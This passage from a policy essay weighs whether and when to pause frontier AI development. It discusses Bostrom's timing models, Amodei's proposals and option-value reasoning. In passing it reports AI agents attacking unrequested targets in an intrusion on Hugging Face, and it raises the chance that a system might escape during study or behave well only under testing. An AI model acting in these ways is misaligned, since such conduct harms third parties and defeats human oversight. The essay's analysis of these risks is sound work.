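The correction matters at lower risks too. PauseAI US cites a 1 in 6 chance of extinction. At those odds, launch would be immediate under the basic rule with Bostrom's death rate, but almost ten years later with the actual rate. The corrected model therefore supports a fairly long pause on a risk estimate that many people in the field would accept, although the result still depends on research cutting the risk by a tenth each year.

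### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

His reason is that researchers can learn much more from a real system than from its weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, that rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months, falls to 25 percent for the following year, and then slows further. On these figures, safety research would cut the risk by less than a quarter in the five years before AGI and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years after it arrives.

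If a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If developers could also bring AGI forward, their best course in Bostrom's model would be to build it as soon as possible and still pause for 1.3 years. PauseAI wants almost the opposite, because it would stop companies before any of them has AGI.

Bostrom is probably right that researchers would learn a lot from the real system, but he assumes the rates of progress rather than measuring them. He also assumes the system becomes dangerous only at launch, so developers can safely study it for a year or more beforehand. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that an AI system can do damage outside a company before the company releases it. A superintelligence might do far more, and if it could escape while researchers were studying it, a pause after building it would come too late.

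Bostrom also models safety tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers would launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. In one scenario, testing raised the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduced the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. This approach resembles Amodei's "multi-step game" and has the same weakness, which is that a system might behave well only during the tests.

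### Who would pause, and what could go wrong

Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends, so the leader would probably need its rivals to stop as well to get the full benefit.

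Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle. Trazzi and PauseAI could support something like this. They would disagree with Bostrom mainly about when it should start and how long it should last.

Bostrom is more worried about a broad government ban. If it started too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when they needed to. A ban might also push development into military projects or countries that care less about safety, and it might create the hardware overhang that Belrose warned about.

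A pause might also never end. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders could have its own reasons to put off the launch. This is a real concern about PauseAI's proposal, which sets demanding conditions for resuming. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. One reader replied that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was much less likely to be too early in 2026.

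### Killing 97 percent to help 3 percent

Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of people a launch would be expected to kill. A reader pointed out that if a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 more years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The simple model would count this as an improvement, though hardly anyone would agree.

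Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. His later models include other things people care about, such as the declining value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if both had the same results on average. A lottery that killed 97 percent would also leave people with very unequal lives, which many would find unfair even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

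The first reply is fair, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem at lower numbers. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches about 32 percent. The same reasoning would justify the certain deaths of almost a third of humanity in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Declining value and discounting can change that figure, but they don't remove the objection.

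The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance also helps the laboratories less than it may seem. Launching a superintelligence is an act, so if the machine killed everyone, the company that launched it would share responsibility for their deaths. It has no such responsibility for most deaths from cancer. If killing is worse than failing to save, the laboratories should accept less risk than a simple count of lives would suggest.

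For anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble is in one way even worse than the lottery, because three percent of humanity could rebuild and have children, while nobody could after extinction.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Some readers thought Bostrom presented superintelligence too much as the only hope for people who want to live longer, when ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from narrow AI, might also slow ageing. Bostrom does consider this in the paper. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait might cause no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now.

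Even smaller advances could justify a longer delay. If narrow tools halved the death rate in his basic model, the best delay, starting from a 50 percent risk, would rise from 9.5 years to nearly 16. This supports PauseAI's plan to keep such tools, if they can reduce deaths that much.

Bostrom's critics wanted him to estimate the chance of a breakthrough against ageing. He examines the rate of safety progress in many scenarios but never estimates that chance, although he agrees that a breakthrough would change his results considerably. He replied that progress against ageing had been slow so far and that it would be hard to get expensive treatments to enough people. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he saw as another reason to pause late. The reply has some force, because an early pause could prevent companies from building general models that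 would have helped medical researchers.

Others asked why Bostrom had left out brain preservation, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods had worked for decades, but noted that hardly anyone used them. If he is right, many people who die during a pause may not be lost for good, as long as they can be persuaded to sign up. Their reluctance also raises a doubt about his model, because people who turn down even a cheap chance of a much longer life may not want to risk everyone's survival to get it.

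### The people left out

Haggstrom was dismayed that Bostrom had written a paper about the interests of people now alive, even though Bostrom had argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Haggstrom thought the restriction to existing people worked as a "deniability clause" that let Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then say it was only the result of one moral view.

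Bostrom says that his calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thought it could still be part of a more plausible view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implied. This is a common and legitimate way to do philosophy.

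But readers can easily miss the qualification. The abstract mentions a "person-affecting stance", a term few people outside philosophy will know, and Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) passed the term on to readers of a general economics blog. Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally, and that the paper will encourage Amodei to go faster.

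Haggstrom also objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think you had lost your mind. He offers no survey, and the answers might depend on how the question was asked, but he is surely right that many people would refuse odds that are acceptable under the model. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about getting their consent.

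Bostrom considers that people care about one another. An old woman might prefer to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer to speed it up for hers. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, which seems plausible for relatives alive now. But they cannot cancel out for people who don't exist yet, because those people have no wishes that could balance ours.

Even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes the results. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With Bostrom's death rate and a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, reducing the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 7 percent.

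Bostrom answered such criticism by saying that governments spend far more on people alive today than on protecting distant generations. One of his supporters added that birth rates are falling and that voters put cheap fuel ahead of the climate. But people can care more about themselves than about the future and still care whether humanity goes extinct. On the reader's assumption, they would keep nine-tenths of the benefit for themselves and still choose to wait twice as long.

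### Barnett on the harm of a pause

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, agrees with Bostrom about the importance of people alive today and goes further, arguing that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of people by delaying medical progress. He says that if he had cancer and someone prevented a cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed him, even if others called it a missed benefit.

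Barnett also rejects the argument that the huge number of possible future people should decide whether to delay AI. If there could be more than 10^23 of them, he says, the billions of people alive now would hardly count. He finds this conclusion monstrous and would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous. Many people share his discomfort, but pause advocates don't need to rely on such numbers, since extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

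A critic replied that failing to help people is different from harming them, since we wouldn't say that a scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure had harmed the patients who needed it. Barnett answered with the example of someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops her from saving a patient. He thinks governments would do something similar if they forced companies to stop work that could save lives.

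The example is persuasive only if the operation threatens nobody else. If the surgeon's equipment might blow up the hospital, the police would be right to stop her, even if her patient then died. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. If it is, a pause would be a terrible mistake. But we cannot judge the risk from the harm that delay does to patients, so the argument has little force against someone who thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance of extinction.

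Barnett's distinction between force and choice also limits what he can say against Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop voluntarily. Barnett thinks a person who chooses not to advance medicine has done something very different from a government that stops others from advancing it. By that standard, if Anthropic stopped, it would be more like the scientist who retires early, because other companies would be free to carry on.

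## What the laboratories say about stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for not stopping is that less careful companies would carry on without it. Its leaders have said this for years. In 2025 Amodei used this argument to dismiss the idea of a pause, but by September 2026 he was using it to ask for limits that would slow everyone down.

### "Just not possible"

Anthropic was more open to a halt in 2023. In "Core Views on AI Safety", published that year, the company wrote that if alignment proved very hard, it might work towards "halting AI progress in the meantime" while researchers looked for a solution. If alignment proved impossible, it would raise the alarm so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

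In 2025 Amodei said he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing the technology, and that a pause was "just not possible". He said that America's adversaries would continue developing it, and that even modest proposals had left him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

Hostile states and hostile investors are different kinds of obstacle to a slowdown. If China built whatever Anthropic declined to build, Anthropic's restraint might achieve nothing. Opposition from investors only shows that a slowdown would be hard to bring about. It certainly would be, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. But Anthropic's own investors have much the same interest in speed.

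By January 2026 two laboratory heads, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, were saying that they would like to go slower. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if everyone joined it, he answered, "I think so." At the World Economic Forum that month, both men talked about slowing down and named "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not, according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*.

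Hassabis's answer was tentative and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything. Still, it suggests that he was not relying mainly on the argument from benefits, since a pause joined by everyone would also delay the cures he hopes for. Four months earlier, Trazzi had fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices for something similar, though he wanted a public promise.

### Rules that depend on rivals

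Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and reports about the risks of the company's models.

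The change follows from the argument about rivals. If stopping alone only lets a less careful company move ahead, promising to stop alone is a mistake. But pausing is easier for a company with a long lead than for one in a close race, so Anthropic was now keeping its promise mainly for the times when it would be easiest to keep. Close races are also when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. If Bostrom is right that any lead is now a few months, Anthropic may rarely have a long enough lead to pause.

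In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protections, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* recounts. Such a rule is reasonable for one company but becomes dangerous when several adopt it, because each company that lowers its standards gives the others an excuse to do the same.

Every company in the race can claim that someone worse would take its place, but they cannot all be right unless newcomers keep replacing those who leave. Suppose the companies left one at a time and each departure made a catastrophe more likely. The danger would be greatest with a single company left, but it would disappear when that company stopped too.

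How badly stopping alone fails depends on how many serious rivals there are. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. If so, the two companies could slow the frontier considerably by both stopping, at least until another company caught up. Anthropic's position is much stronger against a demand that it stop alone than against a demand that it stop with OpenAI.

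The two companies' clauses also weaken one possible excuse for refusing Trazzi's request. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for being less careful when their rivals are moving fast. They could equally write one for stopping when their rivals stop.

### A request for brakes

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The next month, employees of several companies made a similar request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort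 to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone was doing it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

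Signing the letter was still a real change for Amodei, who had called a pause impossible the year before. He now agreed that the world lacked the tools for slowing down and that governments should build them. The companies' argument about rivals had become a reason for governments to act, which is roughly how PauseAI uses it.

The letter drew much more support from company leaders than such letters usually do. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, all chief scientists or in similar posts, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Support among ordinary staff is harder to judge. By one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed. Many of the others may never have been asked, so these figures do not show that most employees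 disagreed.

Nate Soares called the letter progress but thought it far from candid. Mowshowitz reproduces his criticism clause by clause in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", though that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, it would be closed at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement about how much it might improve commuting.

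He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI has the potential to wipe us out as well as to cure ageing. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better but thought that far fewer people would have signed it, and he is probably right. One OpenAI employee who signed told his followers that he remained on the side of eliminating death and disease, and that he would "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". People who worry about delayed cures and people who worry about extinction could both support the letter because it left open how long any slowdown should last. The vague language helped to build the coalition, but it also means that we can learn little from the signatures about what the signatories would do if the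 tools existed.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would work, because it was addressed to Washington and employees have most influence over their own managers. The commenter compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little effect on policy. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the laboratories to begin designing these mechanisms voluntarily. Employees could also have asked their own chief executives to promise to pause if the others did, which would not have required the government's help.

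### Amodei changes his mind about speed

Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

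His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What would happen | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments | Each company; Anthropic committed to this at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government help where competition law stands in the way |
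| Global coordination | Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance | Governments |

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align their models and put safeguards in place, not to halt training. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explaining the difference between pausing and pacing by comparing AI to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. On that interpretation, AI could keep improving about as quickly as people are used to, and patients might lose very little.

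Amodei still began with the benefits. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of those benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He mentioned his father again, and said he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Yet Amodei also thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he did not say how many people might die from the delay. If AI could prevent about nine million cancer deaths a year, as assumed earlier, a two-year delay would result in about 18 million deaths. The real number could be far lower, because progress would continue and treatments might arrive less than two years late. But Amodei was again willing to accept some delay in exchange for safety, so he cannot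 object to a pause simply because people would die while they waited.

He thought a pause had made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent. Studying alignment with them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers much more to learn from.

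This is a good argument about alignment research, and Bostrom makes a similar one for pausing late. But governments also need time. The July signatories said that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down, and governments could have spent three years working on inspections, chip tracking and treaties without needing a better model to study.

Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Parmy Olson's column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026), draws attention to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. If they understand so little, a year or two may not be enough. That same month, PauseAI's chief executive was asking for a treaty between Trump and Xi to pause frontier development altogether.

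Others doubted whether Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggested that the plan might be meant to pre-empt government regulation, and asked who would choose the supposedly independent evaluators.

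There are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Amodei promised that developers could do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But an agreement that suits the leader may still make everyone safer, so it may be worth letting a company keep its lead if it would not accept a slowdown otherwise.

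### The lead over China

Amodei's argument about rivals has always been partly about China. American companies could in principle agree among themselves, especially with an exemption from competition law, but their agreement would not bind a Chinese laboratory. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged American policymakers to tighten controls on chips and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It also wanted democracies to adopt AI faster. In the September essay, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

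Amodei did include China in his plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible cooperation, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. But the columnist noticed that Amodei also wanted the United States to widen its lead while slowing down, and that China has little reason to cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind.

The columnist used a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that there is anything to win. Both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In what the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

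The columnist thinks Amodei was planning for Subversion and trying to prevent it by restricting China's supply of chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would therefore be more useful than tightening chip controls. Amodei gave one sentence to sharing evidence and three paragraphs to chip controls. The model is too simple to settle the matter, since a China without enough chips could not sprint far even if it had little fear of a catastrophe. But chip controls may also make Chinese leaders less willing to trust American warnings.

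Verification would be difficult too. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI was the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objected that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China and the United States would both have to let them in.

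Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, but Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, although it is much less than an agreement to slow down.

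The United States may not need China's agreement at first. In *America First*, mtslive asked whether the United States could slow down alone, since it was the only country able to produce a frontier model. Amodei's own proposals give this idea some support. He wants to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, their progress would also slow when American companies slowed down. Nobody knows by how much, and a long American pause would give Chinese companies time to develop their own methods.

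Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time, show China that it is serious, and start negotiations. If China still insisted on racing to superintelligence, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This answers part of Amodei's objection, because a pause that ends if negotiations fail would not simply give China the lead. It could still reduce the American lead, and officials might disagree about when the talks had failed.

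### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believed that companies could build it safely.

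The word "undesirable" goes beyond the argument about rivals. If every country joined a pause and inspectors could verify it, authoritarian states would not get ahead, so Amodei would have to base his objection on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. His position differs from that of Hassabis, who thought he would support such a pause. It is also hard to reconcile with the full pause at the top of Amodei's list of possible agreements with China, unless he regards that as a last resort.

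Lifland disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and seemed to think that slowing down within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, the argument about rivals shows both that Anthropic cannot solve the problem alone and that Amodei's plan is too weak.

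Amodei also explained how he thinks Anthropic influences its rivals. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that by staying ahead Anthropic also speeds up the field.

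Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to be careful. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the added care makes up for the added racing. He also noted that Amodei concedes a company can influence its rivals to some extent without being in the lead. Anthropic could therefore slow down somewhat without losing all its influence, though it would probably lose most of it if it stopped for years.

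The arguments against stopping alone don't give the companies a good reason to refuse the conditional pause that Trazzi asked for, because no company would have to stop while a less careful rival continued. A more practical objection is that companies would need to know that their rivals had stopped, and another is that American competition law may prevent them from agreeing to limit their work. But embedded evaluators could help with verification, and Amodei already wants the government to help with the legal problem.

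Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a company can slow down by itself while it argues for a wider agreement. This is close to what Reichstadter asked of Anthropic, although Reichstadter wanted a complete stop. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared standards. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as also wanting governments to make international coordination a top priority.

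Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and he did not make this depend on what its rivals did. But those rivals might well carry on, so by his usual argument stopping would achieve little even then. He may think that Anthropic's departure would be a powerful warning, or that a company should not build something it expects to cause a catastrophe, even if someone else will. Reichstadter could give both reasons for stopping now, and Amodei would have to answer that the danger is not yet great enough.

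## Whether benefits count for nothing after a catastrophe

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Many pause advocates think a much smaller doubt should be enough reason to stop, because a cure for cancer is worth nothing if everyone is dead. That is true, but the laboratories have to decide before they know whether there will be a catastrophe.

### Before and after

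Hardly anyone disputes that AI's benefits would end if humanity went extinct, since nobody would be left to take a medicine or live a longer life.

The point is less decisive when a company is choosing whether to build. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent and AI would otherwise prevent nine million cancer deaths a year, the company can expect to prevent 7.2 million a year on average, which is still an enormous benefit. The risk would cancel the whole benefit only if extinction were certain, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

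Besides the lost fifth, extinction would take away the lives that people would have had without AI. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 20 percent risk of extinction means 1.66 billion expected deaths. If curing cancer saved 7.2 million lives a year, it would take about 230 years to save as many. Curing cancer alone could not justify that risk, so the laboratories would need something closer to Amodei's full list of cures to justify it.

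Benefits that people enjoy before a catastrophe still count. If AI cures a woman of leukaemia five years before a catastrophe kills her, she has had five good years, and her death doesn't undo them. Similarly, the doctors of Pompeii did not waste their time treating patients who later died in the eruption of Vesuvius.

Still, these early benefits are small beside what everyone would lose. Suppose frontier AI prevented all 60 million deaths a year for five years and then killed everyone. It would have given 300 million people at most five extra years each, or 1.5 billion years of life. If people have 40 years left on average, they would lose 332 billion years to extinction, more than 200 times as much. If AI also made everyone's life twice as good during those five years, the gain would still be only about an eighth of the loss. Some of the early benefits would also come from existing models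 and narrow tools, which people would keep during a pause.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Extinction differs from most bad outcomes because nobody can correct it afterwards. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) showed that a reversible choice is worth more than an irreversible one, as long as waiting brings information. The extra worth is called option value. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea based on people's dislike of risk.

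The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. If the owners keep the forest, they can still clear it later, but once they clear it they cannot get it back.

Suppose the owners of a forest could clear it for farmland worth 100. The forest itself is worth 160 if its plants contain a valuable drug and 20 if they don't, and both are equally likely. On average the forest is worth 90, so owners who had to decide today would clear it. But if researchers could study the plants first, the owners would keep the forest if they found the drug and clear it if they didn't, which is worth 130 on average. The chance to find out is therefore worth 30, the difference between 130 and the 100 from clearing today. The owners should wait unless the harvests they lose in the meantime are worth more than that.

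Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. If A and B are the uncertain values of the two choices, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the option value is:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The left-hand term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the right-hand term is the value of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. This difference also applies to people who don't mind risk. Fisher admits that generations of economists, including himself, overlooked it because they compared only the averages.

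Arrow and Fisher themselves pointed out that an irreversible choice can still be the right one, in a passage that *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes. If farming were worth 200, the owners should clear the forest at once, because no discovery about the plants would change their minds. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if further study cannot reduce the uncertainty.

Option value can also be fairly small in practice. The OECD describes research on Costa Rica's tropical forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Option value may likewise matter less for AI than the size of the risk, for which people's estimates range from 2 to 97 percent.

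### Learning by waiting and learning by building

If governments delay superintelligence for ten years and then find that it would have been safe, companies can still build it, and most people now alive will still benefit. If companies build it now and it kills everyone, nobody can go back and wait. This is the irreversibility argument for a pause, and it is strongest for people who are unsure how dangerous AI is. Someone who is certain that AI is safe, or certain that it is dangerous, does not expect to learn anything that would change the decision.

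The argument assumes that people will learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without developing a site from information they can get only by developing it. Biologists can study medicinal plants while the forest is still standing. But an oil company may not know whether there is oil off the coast of California until it drills. When only development provides the information, the case for some development becomes stronger.

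Amodei and Bostrom both think AI safety researchers learn most from powerful models. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn both by developing a technology and by waiting. Development is risky because people cannot undo it, while waiting delays benefits they would rather have sooner. The paper calls the 2023 open letter for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

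That judgement dates from June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that summer. Hindsight is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on one. If a technology had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, people would survive 19 times out of 20 and could then say that the warnings had been wrong. The paper's point about learning is stronger, since even PauseAI does not think the models built so far threatened human existence.

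The comparison with oil also supports some restraint. An oil company drills an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil before it develops the whole field. AI developers might likewise learn a lot by building a model slightly stronger than the last and then stopping to study it. *Technology Speed Limits* presents a model in which restraint today is valuable because it lets people halt tomorrow if they learn that the technology is too dangerous. But nobody knows which AI model would be the one that people could not undo. Exploratory wells sometimes blow out, and a single comparable accident with AI might kill everyone.

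*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when developers should stop to learn if they are going to continue afterwards. It describes safety knowledge, S, with this equation:

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S

Here F is the capability of the models and s is the share of effort that goes into safety. Researchers add knowledge at a rate that depends on their effort, y(s), and on how much that effort yields, σ(F), which may increase as models improve. Some of what they already know goes out of date as capability grows. If d equals ln 2, half of their existing knowledge is still current after each one-unit gain in capability.

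In that case, only an eighth of what researchers learn three units before the most dangerous model will still be useful when developers build it. This favours a late pause, as Bostrom recommends. But learning late leaves people less protected from all the earlier models. If knowledge keeps its full value and the yield stays the same, it is best to learn first. The irreversibility argument therefore supports stopping before the step that nobody can undo, but it does not show that developers should stop now.

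### A ten-year wait

Waiting can also make AI safer, and a simple calculation shows how much safer it would have to become. Suppose the aim is to give people now alive the best chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. Waiting is better if:

(1 − later risk) × (1 − share lost by delay) > 1 − present risk

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, or about 7.5 percent of the people now alive.

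Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, leaving people an 80 percent chance of survival. Suppose also that they have a 92.5 percent chance of living through a ten-year wait. If research during those ten years cut the launch risk to 10 percent, their overall chance of survival would be 0.90 × 0.925, or about 83 percent, so they should wait. If research cut the risk only to 15 percent, their chance would be about 79 percent, slightly worse than with a launch today. The two choices are equally good when the later risk is about 13.5 percent. To reach that level in ten years, researchers would have to cut the remaining risk by almost 4 percent a year.

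| Risk of a launch today | Risk in ten years at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | None; a ten-year wait loses even if the risk falls to zero |
| 10 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 1 in 6 | 9.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 45.9 percent |
| 95 percent | 94.6 percent |

People who think the danger is very high can justify a pause even if they expect it to reduce the risk only a little. If the risk is 95 percent, a reduction of less than half a percentage point is enough to justify waiting ten years. If it is 5 percent, the median estimate among AI researchers, ten years is too long, although a one-year wait would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk to about 4.3 percent.

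The calculation is too favourable to the laboratories in that it assumes the cures would arrive at once and leaves out the value of the ten years themselves. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, people who wait get another decade of ordinary life first. But death rates will rise as the people now alive grow older, which somewhat strengthens the case against a long delay.

The calculation also treats an all-or-nothing gamble as no worse than a guaranteed loss equal to the gamble's average loss. Many people would disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the economic effects of advanced AI, reports results that are "extremely sensitive" to how strongly humanity dislikes risk. Someone who strongly dislikes risk might wait even if research would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 15 percent. The paper also concludes, even on fairly conservative assumptions, that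 society spends far too little on AI safety. If so, the chance of catastrophe after a wait depends partly on how much people spend on safety in the meantime.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

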